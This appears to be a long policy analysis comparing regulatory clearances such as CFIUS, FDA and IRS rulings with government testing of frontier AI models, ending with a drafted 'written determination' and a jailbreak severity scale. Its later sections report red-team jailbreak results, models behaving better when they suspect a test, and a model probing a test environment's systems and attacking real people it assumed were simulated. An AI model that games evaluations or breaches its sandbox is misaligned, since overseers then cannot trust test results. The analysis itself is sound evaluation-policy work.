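A case can therefore take up to 120 days, though most end sooner. The Committee can't end a case by staying silent. If it decides after the review that it doesn't need to investigate, a Treasury official must promptly tell the companies in writing that the case is closed (CustomsMobile, 2020). The 30-day access window for AI models has no such requirement.

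The Committee clears a deal when it has no unresolved national security concerns. Officials may still have found a risk, but decided that another law deals with it or that the companies can reduce it. For example, they might let Solvik buy the Texas firm if only American staff can see the Air Force's repair schedules. The Treasury Department explains that the Committee can negotiate or impose such conditions, and can fine companies that break them. In 2025 the Committee cleared 15 notices after adopting such conditions.

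### What the clearance prevents

The protection is called a *safe harbour*. Under FindLaw's *Finality of actions under section 721*, the power to block a deal or order a sale "shall not be exercised" once the Committee has told the companies in writing that the deal is outside its authority or that it has concluded all action, or once the President has announced a decision not to intervene.

The Committee can reopen a cleared deal if a company gave it false or misleading material information or left out something material. It can also reopen one if a company materially breaks the agreed conditions or misleads the agencies that monitor compliance.

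Because this list does not include a change of mind, the government could not use its CFIUS powers to undo the purchase if a new Treasury secretary thought Solvik should never have got clearance, or if relations with Norway worsened. This is a much stronger promise than Anthropic got in Commerce's letter of June 30. It is also riskier for the government, which cannot reverse a mistaken clearance unless the companies misled it or broke their conditions. The Committee therefore has a strong reason to settle those conditions before it clears a deal.

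The safe harbour covers only the powers in section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the law the Committee applies. Commerce is a member of the Committee, but its approval of Solvik's purchase would not stop it from later requiring an export licence for the Texas firm's software. A similar clearance for an AI model would have to name the export-control powers too, or an order like the June 12 order could still take the model offline. Congress could also pass a new law about a company that already had clearance.

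### TikTok and the cost of not filing

In November 2017 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, bought Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers. ByteDance did not notify CFIUS. The next year it merged Musical.ly into TikTok, which soon became one of the most popular apps in the United States.

The Committee opened a review in 2019, two years after ByteDance bought Musical.ly. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business within 90 days. By then ByteDance could not simply hand back Musical.ly, because its users and technology had become part of a much larger product.

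ByteDance may have thought it had no reason to file, since Musical.ly had its headquarters in Shanghai. But a notice could have settled whether the Committee had authority over the deal, and companies are also protected if the Committee tells them in writing that it does not. Without a written answer, they stay at risk. HSF Kramer notes that the Committee's power to call in a deal never expires, and Hunton's *Federal Court Affirms Broad Largely Unreviewable Presidential Powers to Force Divestment* warns that the President can order a sale even after the deal has closed.

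Filing might not have protected TikTok. The Committee could have refused to clear the purchase in 2017 or demanded strict controls on users' data, and clearance would not have stopped Congress from passing the 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban. But ByteDance would have faced any objections from the Committee when it had far less to lose.

A voluntary system can attract hundreds of filings a year because companies that don't file risk losing the business later, and clearance removes that risk. The published terms of the AI testing framework offer developers no such protection for taking part.

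### What evidence did the government owe Ralls?

Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, also filed only after its purchase. In March 2012 it acquired four wind-farm projects in Oregon, one inside restricted airspace used by US military aircraft and the others nearby. After the Navy raised concerns, the Committee told Ralls that the Defense Department intended to start a review. Ralls then filed its own notice on June 28, according to Akin Gump's *Court Orders CFIUS to Increase Transparency but Rejects Review of Presidential Determination* (2014).

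Ralls sent written arguments, answered questions and gave officials a presentation. But the officials never showed Ralls the evidence against the purchase, so the company had to guess what worried them. The Committee issued an order restricting the project, and 57 days later President Obama replaced it with one that required Ralls to sell. The company's interests were worth $6 million, according to the trial court record.

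Ralls sued, arguing that the government had taken its property without a fair procedure. It could not ask a court to decide whether the wind farms were dangerous, because Congress had put the President's findings beyond judicial review. But in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the procedure was unfair. It held that before the President blocked the deal, the government should have told Ralls what it planned to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

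The government argued that national security justified its procedure and that Ralls had been given plenty of chances to speak. The judges answered that national security justified withholding only the classified evidence. A company can't correct a mistake if it doesn't know what officials believe. The judges weren't sure that a fairer procedure would have changed the President's mind, but they refused to assume that Ralls would have lost anyway.

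The appeals court sent the case to the trial court so that Ralls could see the unclassified evidence and respond, but it did not give Ralls its wind farms back. vLex's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports that the government later handed over some documents. Seeing the unclassified evidence may not help a company much if most of the important evidence is classified.

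The decision may also help fewer companies than it appears to. JD Supra points out that Ralls already owned the wind farms, whereas most companies file before they close a deal. A buyer that waits for permission may find it harder to show that the government took its property. If so, that buyer would have a weaker constitutional claim than Ralls did, although it would also have less to lose.

The same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, has applied these principles outside foreign investment. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for vehicles, on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which barred it from some government contracts. In August 2026, the court ruled in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it. Officials can sometimes act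 first and explain later, but only if they have a specific reason. The Pentagon warned that companies might use the extra time to hide their ties to Beijing. The judges were not persuaded, partly because Hesai had been on the list before and already knew of the Pentagon's interest.

The *Hesai* ruling came too late for Anthropic to use in June. Anthropic would also have had to show that the Constitution protected its interest in serving foreign users. Even then, officials could have argued that they had to act at once because people might already be misusing Fable 5. That is a plausible reason for giving 90 minutes' notice, but it would not explain why they could not have shown Anthropic their unclassified evidence during the next 18 days.

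### Delays and repeat filings

The Committee handled 347 filings in 2025, of which 207 were notices and 140 were declarations. It reports clearing 67% of deals within the initial period of 30 days for a declaration or 45 days for a notice. It went on to investigate 114 of the notices. Cases that closed during the investigation took 82.8 days on average, with a median of 91.

These figures exclude days when a lapse in government funding stopped the clock, as it did from October 1 to November 12, 2025. They also don't show the total wait when a company withdraws a notice and submits it again, a practice called "pull-and-refile". If Solvik and the Committee are still arguing on day 85 about who may see the Air Force's schedules, Solvik can withdraw and refile, which gives both sides up to 90 more days. Solvik may wait almost six months for an answer, but the Committee's statistics will show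 two notices, each handled on time.

Companies withdrew and refiled 25% of notices in 2025, up from 20% in 2024 and 18% in 2023, according to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026). A deadline arguably means little if officials can expect a company to restart the review period by refiling. Solvik could refuse to refile, but the Committee might then send the deal to the President and recommend blocking it.

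Refiling can still be better for both sides than a rushed refusal, because it gives them time to agree on conditions. Companies abandoned only 10 of the 61 notices they withdrew in 2025. But if the Committee often needs more than 90 days, it would be more honest to set a longer limit and report how long each deal takes from the first filing to the final answer.

To speed up the process, the Treasury started a pilot programme in 2025 that collects information from known investors before they file. On July 29, 2026, it launched a modernised filing portal, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report Alongside Launch of Modernized Portal* (2026). Neither change does much about staffing, and the Committee acknowledged "considerable staffing shortages" during the funding lapses.

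### Secrecy and politics

The Committee must keep a company's information confidential, including the fact that it has filed. Solvik would know what the Committee had decided, but a competitor or an Air Force contractor would have to hear it from Solvik. The Committee publishes annual statistics without naming the companies. Another buyer planning a similar deal couldn't look up the conditions Solvik accepted, whereas it could look up an SEC no-action letter.

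*Ralls* did not change this, because it gives only the company involved access to evidence. Inside Defense reported an early assessment that the ruling would probably do little to make reviews more transparent. Confidentiality encourages companies to be frank about their owners, customers and technology, and Congress gets a classified version of the annual report. But the Committee could publish more about how it reasons without revealing a company's secrets, for instance by describing typical risks and the conditions it accepted.

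Political pressure is harder to detect in a confidential process. Officially, the Committee considers only national security, must base any conditions on an analysis of the risk, and has senior officials certify its conclusions. Companies filed 2,263 notices in the decade to 2025, and the President decided only nine cases in that time. That count understates his influence, because a company that expects him to block its deal can withdraw first.

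The sale of U.S. Steel to Japan's Nippon Steel shows why critics worry. In March 2024, an election year, President Biden said that U.S. Steel should stay in American hands, before the Committee had finished its review. The Committee later failed to agree on the risk and left the decision to Biden, who blocked the sale in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review that April and allowed the sale in June, on conditions that gave the government a "golden share" in U.S. Steel. Biden may have believed that Japanese ownership was a security risk, and Trump's conditions may have reduced it. But when a president announces his view before the experts report, outsiders can't easily tell whether the evidence affected the result. Trump could reverse Biden's refusal because the safe harbour protects only clearances. Now that the sale has been cleared, a later president could not use the same powers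 to undo it unless the companies had misled officials or broken their conditions.

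## What the instruments have in common and where AI models differ

No-action letters, tax rulings, device approvals and foreign-investment clearances all give a company a written answer it can use. They differ in whom they bind and how easily officials can withdraw them. A CAISI test of an AI model currently gives the developer much less.

| | CFTC no-action letter | IRS private letter ruling | FDA premarket approval | CFIUS clearance | CAISI test |
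|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | Staff of one division | The IRS | The FDA | A committee of agencies | CAISI |
| Who is bound | That division | The IRS, with exceptions | The company, and states that want different safety rules | The Committee and the President, in their powers over the deal | Nobody |
| Whose facts | The company's, certified as true | The taxpayer's, under penalty of perjury | The company's, after close FDA review | The companies' and the government's own | CAISI's results, from a copy the developer supplies |
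| Scope | The activity in the request | One taxpayer's transaction | One device, as designed and labelled | One deal | The version tested |
| Term | Sometimes unlimited | Until revoked | Until withdrawn | Permanent | None |
| What reopens it | Changed facts or a change of mind | False or changed facts, new law or a change of view | New evidence, or a new look at old evidence | False information or broken conditions | Nothing named in advance |
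| Publication | The letter and the request | Yes, without names | A summary of the evidence | Annual statistics only | Optional, and paused in 2026 |
| Court review | Disputed | In a dispute over the tax owed | Yes | Of the procedure, but not the President's findings | Unlikely |

Under each of the four older instruments, officials base their answer on stated facts, and the company can lose its protection if those facts were false or if it departs from them. How firm the answer is depends partly on what it covers. Solvik, the invented Norwegian buyer, acquires the Texas firm only once, so the Committee can clear the deal for good. But a heart catheter stays on sale for years, so the FDA keeps the power to withdraw its approval.

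An AI model also stays on sale, but its developer keeps changing it. It is harder to test than a catheter, because attackers look for weaknesses that the testers missed and the model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

### One set of weights, several products

A developer releases a *configuration*. It includes the weights, the classifiers, the tools the model can use, the people who can use it and the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message). Changing any of these can change the risk.

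Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 had the same weights. In one test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to give the public roughly the older model's performance, because its classifiers passed such work to Opus 4.8. Almost all of the difference between the two products therefore depended on those classifiers.

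The system prompt can matter just as much. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 behaved appropriately 58% of the time without a system prompt and 96% of the time with the one Anthropic had prepared for its own website. This gap is much larger than the margins of error, which are themselves wide. A company that built a counselling app on Fable 5 would write its own system prompt, so officials could learn little about that app from the 96% figure.

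Users are part of the configuration because an answer that is useful to one person can be dangerous when given to another. For example, security professionals break into networks to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic explains that this work differs from a criminal's in who is doing it and under what authorisation, which a classifier can't easily tell from a request. A version suitable for a bank's security team may therefore be unsuitable for the public.

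Developers also change these parts after testing. On June 11, two days after launch, Anthropic updated its system card because it had changed the safeguards that stop people from using Fable 5 to build rival frontier models. By the end of the month it had also trained the new cyber classifier. It described its published results on Fable 5's handling of harmful requests as a "point-in-time snapshot", because it updates system prompts and classifiers on a different schedule from its models. Officials could not sensibly have told Anthropic to freeze everything, because Anthropic could not then have blocked Amazon's technique.

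Even one tester's results may concern different versions. UK AISI measured Mythos 5's hacking ability on early checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, but attacked the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anyone combining the two results would have to assume that the weights did not change in any important way between the checkpoints and the launch.

Test results for one version of a model may not apply to the next. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. UK AISI's results for Mythos 5 could not replace tests of the new version. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance to attack can improve or worsen from one version to the next, and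 does so unevenly across types of harm.

Testing the launch version also comes too late for some risks, because a developer's staff may use a model for months before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise in that period, and that many of them depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo, which tests AI models, wants outside evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. It has a commercial interest in this proposal because it is trying to become such an evaluator, but its point about timing is sound.

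### What testers manage to find

Testers can report only what they got a model to do. UK AISI had Mythos 5 attack simulated computer networks. The model completed an attack on one company network in six of ten attempts. On a similar network with some basic security added, it never finished, although it reached step 21 of 23. UK AISI thought the model would probably have done better if it could process more text, so the scores may be too low. But the networks had no human defenders, so an attack that worked there might fail against a real company.

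Cheating can make a score too high. UK AISI described a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to catch cheating, but treats its count as a minimum because the monitor may miss some attempts.

The attacks on Fable 5's cyber safeguards show how much a result depends on who is testing and how.

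| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two narrow ones |
| Private competition | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then parts of longer attacks |
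| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack | A working attack on a Firefox flaw, but no universal jailbreak |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5's launch safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

The 1,000 hours Anthropic cited at launch therefore came from people attacking a different model. SecurityWeek described the competition as lasting over 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, and its readers would naturally have assumed the target was Fable 5. Anthropic did explain the difference in its system card, and it acknowledged that participants could not automate their attacks at scale or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the classifier blocked them.

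Real attackers might be able to try again after a block and split a task into smaller pieces. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could do both. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of cyber tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards. This is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were much stronger, although Anthropic designed both the attacker and the defence.

The rules for paying testers can also limit what they find. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in an earlier trial of similar classifiers, participants were paid once they obtained answers with half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Some might have found stronger attacks if they had been paid to keep going.

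For these reasons, the effort an attack takes is often more informative than whether anyone succeeds. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found weaknesses in every system the institute had tested, but for two models released six months apart, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to break one as the other. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's red-team lead similarly said that some developers' latest models might take 30 minutes to break and others five hours. Reporting only that testers had broken all these models would hide a difference that matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to allow a release.

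### The arithmetic of a passed test

Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours attacking a model and find no universal jailbreak. If people discover such jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next, and the safeguards stay the same, then the chance of finding none in *t* hours is e^(−rt).

A 95% upper bound is the rate at which testers would have had only a 5% chance of finding nothing. Solving e^(−1,000r) = 0.05 gives *r* = 0.003, or about 3 discoveries per 1,000 hours. At this confidence level, the test therefore can't rule out attackers finding a universal jailbreak every 333 hours on average. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this kind of limit to a statistical result from 1983.

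After a model's public launch, attackers may spend far more hours on it than the testers did. If 1,000 people each spend 50 hours attacking it, that adds up to 50,000 hours.

| True rate of discovery | Chance of passing a 1,000-hour test | Chance that someone breaks it within 50,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 hours | Less than 0.01% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 37% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 90% | 99% |
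| 1 per 100,000 hours | 99% | 39% |
| 1 per 1,000,000 hours | 99.9% | 5% |

The test is very good at catching the weakest model in the table. But a model with a true rate of 1 per 10,000 hours will probably pass and then almost certainly be broken after launch. One successful attack may be enough, because whoever finds it can share it with others. Testers could distinguish this model from the one in the last row only by testing for far more hours or using better attacks.

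A classifier's success rate can mislead in the same way. If it blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). But a missed request doesn't always cause harm. In the few cases where Amazon's technique still got past the new classifier, Anthropic expected the answer to lack the detail an attacker would need.

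Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attacker repeats a request that the classifier recognises, it may block every copy, and the chance of success will be lower than 63%. The chance may be higher than 63% if the attacker learns from each block and tries something new. Progress per hour also varies between attackers. UK AISI's experts made more progress in a few days than the public competition did in roughly 1,000 hours, though the two groups had different tools and goals. Applying the table to Fable 5 assumes that future attackers will be about as skilled as the competitors, which UK AISI's results give good reason to doubt.

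Kaur calculates how much a clean result should change an official's mind. Suppose the official thinks it equally likely that a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 100 dangerous requests or to 1 in 200. Testers try 520 requests, the number in a widely used public test set, and get no harmful answers. The official should then lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. But if the two possible rates were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result should lower it only to about 44%.

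Officials can learn a lot from an ordinary test about common failures, but very little about rare ones. This is a problem because help with a devastating attack may be a rare failure. Kaur shows that even 100,000 independent requests can't halve the odds of the higher of two possible failure rates if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

Better attacks can help more than extra requests. In another of Kaur's examples, an attack would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe drop to a ninth of what they were. Testers would need about 4,400 ordinary requests to learn as much about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. However, they would learn nothing from the failure of an attack that breaks 90% of both kinds of model. These percentages are hard to estimate in practice because nobody has a large collection of frontier models already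 known to be safe or unsafe.

Small failure rates also matter more when many people use a model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* warns that, with millions of interactions a day, even a small rate could produce a steady stream of harmful answers. The study's automated attacker needed no human expert, and most of its successes came in the first one or two steps.

### When the model suspects a test

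These calculations also assume that a product behaves the same in a test as in normal use. That is reasonable for a catheter, but less so for a language model, which can often recognise a test.

In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported on tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model reliably follows its intended goals, the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier alignment evaluation, in which four models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The researchers studied whether the models sabotaged safety research and whether they could tell the scenarios from real use.

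The 96% figure does not mean that Mythos 5.2 was sure it was in a test, or that its suspicion made it behave better. It would also help to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work, because if it does so almost all the time, its behaviour in the test may be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but only 7% when peralice added a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice called the results tentative. They still matter to officials, because a clean result from Fable 5.2 could partly reflect its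 knowledge that it was being tested, and testing Fable 5.1 would not have revealed the problem.

The other analysis, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), examined Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge decided that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of the audit's transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema found that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness had changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, an official can't tell whether to correct the audit's results slightly or ignore them.

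Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. During one of UK AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on. Its targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to dismiss a bad result just because the model thought it was in a test.

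A model's awareness that it is being tested probably matters least when testers attack classifiers, because classifiers block requests regardless of what the main model believes. It matters most when officials want to know what a model will choose to do without supervision. Apollo Research (2026) argues that to deal with this problem, outside testers need access to examine and alter a model's internal workings. Without that access, it argues, governments may soon struggle to verify claims about whether a model will stay under human control.

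Monitoring after launch can catch problems that testers missed, but officials should not assume that it will make up for a weak test. One common method is to have a second AI system review a model's actions and the reasoning text it writes as it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make this kind of monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI's researchers had expected.

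### From a test result to a claim

On June 9, 2026, UK AISI could have supported this statement: "We attacked Fable 5's launch safeguards for about two days. We got answers to single harmful questions and completed parts of longer attacks, but could not reliably complete a whole one. Our work continues." The statement specifies the configuration tested, the effort spent and the result, and it would still be true even if someone found a universal jailbreak the next day.

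Anthropic made a more ambitious claim in its system card, where it said it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Testers can check a claim like this if everyone agrees beforehand what counts as a failure. UK AISI got answers to single questions within hours, but no one had found a universal jailbreak by launch, so whether the classifiers had failed by then depends on whether answers to single questions count.

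Anthropic also concluded that Fable 5 gave users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers had activated consistently across its hacking tests. In one test, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though only after an average of 27 turns. This is strong evidence about users who make no effort to avoid the classifiers, but much weaker evidence about determined attackers, who would try to get past them. To support its conclusion for those attackers, Anthropic would have to rely on the red-team results, despite their limits.

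No test could have shown that Fable 5 was safe. Testers would have had to anticipate every later change to its configuration and every future attack. They would also have had to decide how much harm was acceptable, which a test cannot measure. Officials could make that decision, as the FDA does for risky medical devices, if they specified the configuration and the depth of testing and took responsibility for the remaining risk.

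## What a written determination on an AI model could contain

The determination below is an invented draft, built mostly from parts of the older instruments. No government has issued or proposed one like it. The draft assumes that some law or agreement makes the agencies' promises enforceable. A developer would ask for the determination before launching a model, and officials would answer in twelve clauses.

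| Clause | Borrowed from | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts that the developer certifies | IRS letter rulings | Whether the developer hid a known weakness |
| 2. Identifier for the weights and safeguards | FDA premarket approval | Whether officials tested the version on sale |
| 3. Users, uses and risks covered | FDA indications for use | Whether a result for security teams also holds for the public |
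| 4. Tests run, hours spent and access given | The joint report on OpenAI's o1 | Whether "tested" meant an afternoon or a month |
| 5. Findings and confidence | FDA summaries of evidence | Whether a clean result ruled out rare failures |
| 6. Outcome, from a fixed list | CFIUS answers to declarations | Whether silence meant consent |
| 7. Agencies bound | CFIUS clearance | Whether another agency can object later |
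| 8. Term | Wetland determinations, which last five years | Whether an old answer still counts |
| 9. Changes that need no new review | FDA change control plans | Whether a repair cancels the answer |
| 10. Reopening conditions | Critical assumptions in tax pricing agreements | Whether officials simply changed their minds |
| 11. Notice and interim steps before withdrawal | The rulings in *Clarke* and *Ralls* | Whether the developer had a chance to fix the problem |
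| 12. Public summary and classified annex | SEC and IRS publication rules, and CFIUS reports to Congress | What outsiders can rely on |

### Version and scope

Under clause 1, an officer of Larkfield, the fictional developer of Heron, would certify that the testers' copy matched the version Larkfield planned to sell, and would list every bypass the company knew about. The duty to disclose would continue after launch. If an engineer weakened a classifier a month later, Larkfield would have to tell officials, just as a company with a CFTC no-action letter must report material changes.

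A version name doesn't identify a model precisely enough, because the developer decides when to change it. For the weights, officials could record a hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes. Safeguards are harder to specify. A May 2025 report by Anthropic on its safeguards covered classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response, and several of those depend on staff rather than files. The automatic safeguards can also have several parts. In Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, a probe reads the model's internal activity and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second AI system, which helps decide whether to block it. Clause 2 would need hashes for the weights, the probe and the second system, along with the settings at which the probe and second system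 block requests and a plain description of what the staff do.

For clause 3, officials could start from the four groups Anthropic uses to sort cyber requests to Fable 5. Anthropic tries to block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as breaking into a network to test its defences. It allows some low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and aims to allow benign work, such as repairing known flaws.

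Officials shouldn't just refer to a developer's current policy, because developers change what they allow. Anthropic lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, though it still blocks the same search in compiled programs, a technique more often used by attackers. The June shutdown came after Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find software flaws, so by September Anthropic was apparently allowing much of what had led to it. If "jailbreak" meant anything that got past the safeguards, a developer could change its policy so that the same result no longer counted as one. Clause 3 should instead name the harmful results it covers, such as a working attack on widely used software.

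The clause must also say who decides which users qualify. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through the company's verification programmes. A determination on Mythos would have to state what checks Anthropic makes and whether officials can veto a customer. Such a statement would have been useful in the spring of 2026, when officials objected to a South Korean firm that Anthropic had added to its list.

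### Five possible outcomes

Officials would have to choose one of these answers for clause 6:

- **Not covered.** The model or the risk is outside the agencies' remit.
- **No objection.** The agencies will not restrict the release during the term, unless a reopening condition occurs.
- **No objection, on conditions.** The same promise holds while the developer meets the listed conditions.
- **Objection.** The agencies give their reasons and, where they can, the changes that would satisfy them.
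- **No conclusion reached.** The agencies promise nothing, and they state whether they lacked time, access or agreement among themselves.

The possible answers don't include "safe", because tests can't show that a model is safe, or "approved", because readers would take it to mean "safe". The last answer is useful because Larkfield would learn before launch that it had no protection, and could then wait, offer more access or take the risk. Cautious officials might choose this answer too often, so the agencies should publish how many times they give each answer, as CFIUS does.

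Each agency bound under clause 7 would sign the document. If the NSA refused to sign, the document would list it as not bound, so Larkfield would know that the NSA might still object.

### Term, changes and publication

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, Fable 5.1 on September 1 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, gaps of 84 and 69 days. A 90-day term would suit a model like this much better than the five years that a wetland determination lasts. But if five developers each released a new version about every 75 days, officials would have to write about 24 determinations a year, a heavy workload given that CAISI had completed only a little over 40 evaluations in total by May 2026. They would need a shorter determination for versions that differ little from the last one.

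Under clause 9, Larkfield could tighten a safeguard at once and tell officials the next day. It could loosen one only after passing a test that officials had agreed to in advance, and new weights would need a new determination. Developers already plan some of these changes. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September with a temporarily wider "safety margin". Its classifiers also blocked many requests that were probably harmless, while Anthropic worked to reduce these mistakes. A change plan could have set the test that Anthropic had to pass before narrowing the margin.

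The public summary would state the version, outcome, agencies, term and conditions. The annex would contain the exercises, the jailbreaks and any exact threshold that a developer could otherwise aim just below. Companies already publish redacted safety documents. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on its redactions.

### Anthropic's jailbreak scale

Clause 10 depends on telling a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity, a scale it had begun developing with other companies after the shutdown. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

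| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already get the same help elsewhere | The model gives expert-level help, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on one flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

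The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0, however broad or easy the technique is. Assessors can raise the provisional level, for instance if nobody can repair the weakness soon, but they can't lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) includes two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless database attack from common tutorials is CJS-0.

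The July draft appears to be the latest full version. In its September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic still used the four axes and linked to that draft. It described a critical jailbreak as easy to discover, easy to weaponise and universal, on a model that gives attackers a lot of extra help. The company had found no evidence of such a jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.

### Could a score reopen a determination?

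The scale would have been useful in June because assessors using it score what a jailbreak actually gives an attacker. Officials who feared that Amazon's technique could unlock more of Fable 5's abilities would have had to show that it could.

But a rule such as "officials may reopen at CJS-3" would work badly, because adding the scores can rank a less worrying jailbreak above a more worrying one. Capability gain runs from 0 to 4. If the other axes do too, a public trick that gives attackers only slight help with many tasks could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret technique that gives experts powerful help with many tasks, but takes some skill to use, might score only 4 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 10, even though officials should worry about it much more.

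They could avoid this by using the axes separately. Anthropic explains that the first two, capability gain and breadth, describe what the attacker gets, while the last two describe how quickly the jailbreak could cause real trouble. Officials could use the first two to decide whether to reopen a determination, then use the last two to decide how much notice to give. A developer then could not prevent a reopening by persuading the person who found the technique to keep quiet.

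Scores for capability gain can go out of date, because assessors compare the jailbroken model with whatever tools exist at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about it would have helped attackers greatly, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Comparing a jailbreak with what other models can already do makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. In a determination, that comparison would make the reopening condition harder to meet whenever a rival released a better hacking model, even if the danger to hospitals and banks had grown. The industry body Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) warns that moving baselines may allow such "risk creep", but that a fixed baseline could handicap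 a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards. Officials could name the comparison models on the day they sign and keep them until the 90-day term ends. Neither problem should become very large in that time.

Someone also has to score each reported jailbreak. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies dispute the severity of what outside testers find and set their own timetables for repairs. He runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many of these companies, so he has first-hand experience but also an interest in stronger reporting rules. Companies can have good reason to object. SecurityWeek reported that, after an early claim that someone had jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic found that some examples had not come from the model and the rest contained only general information from public sources. A reopening condition should therefore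 require government testers to reproduce the technique on the identified version. It should also leave out the assessor's power to raise a score at will, which officials could use to reopen a determination whenever they changed their minds.

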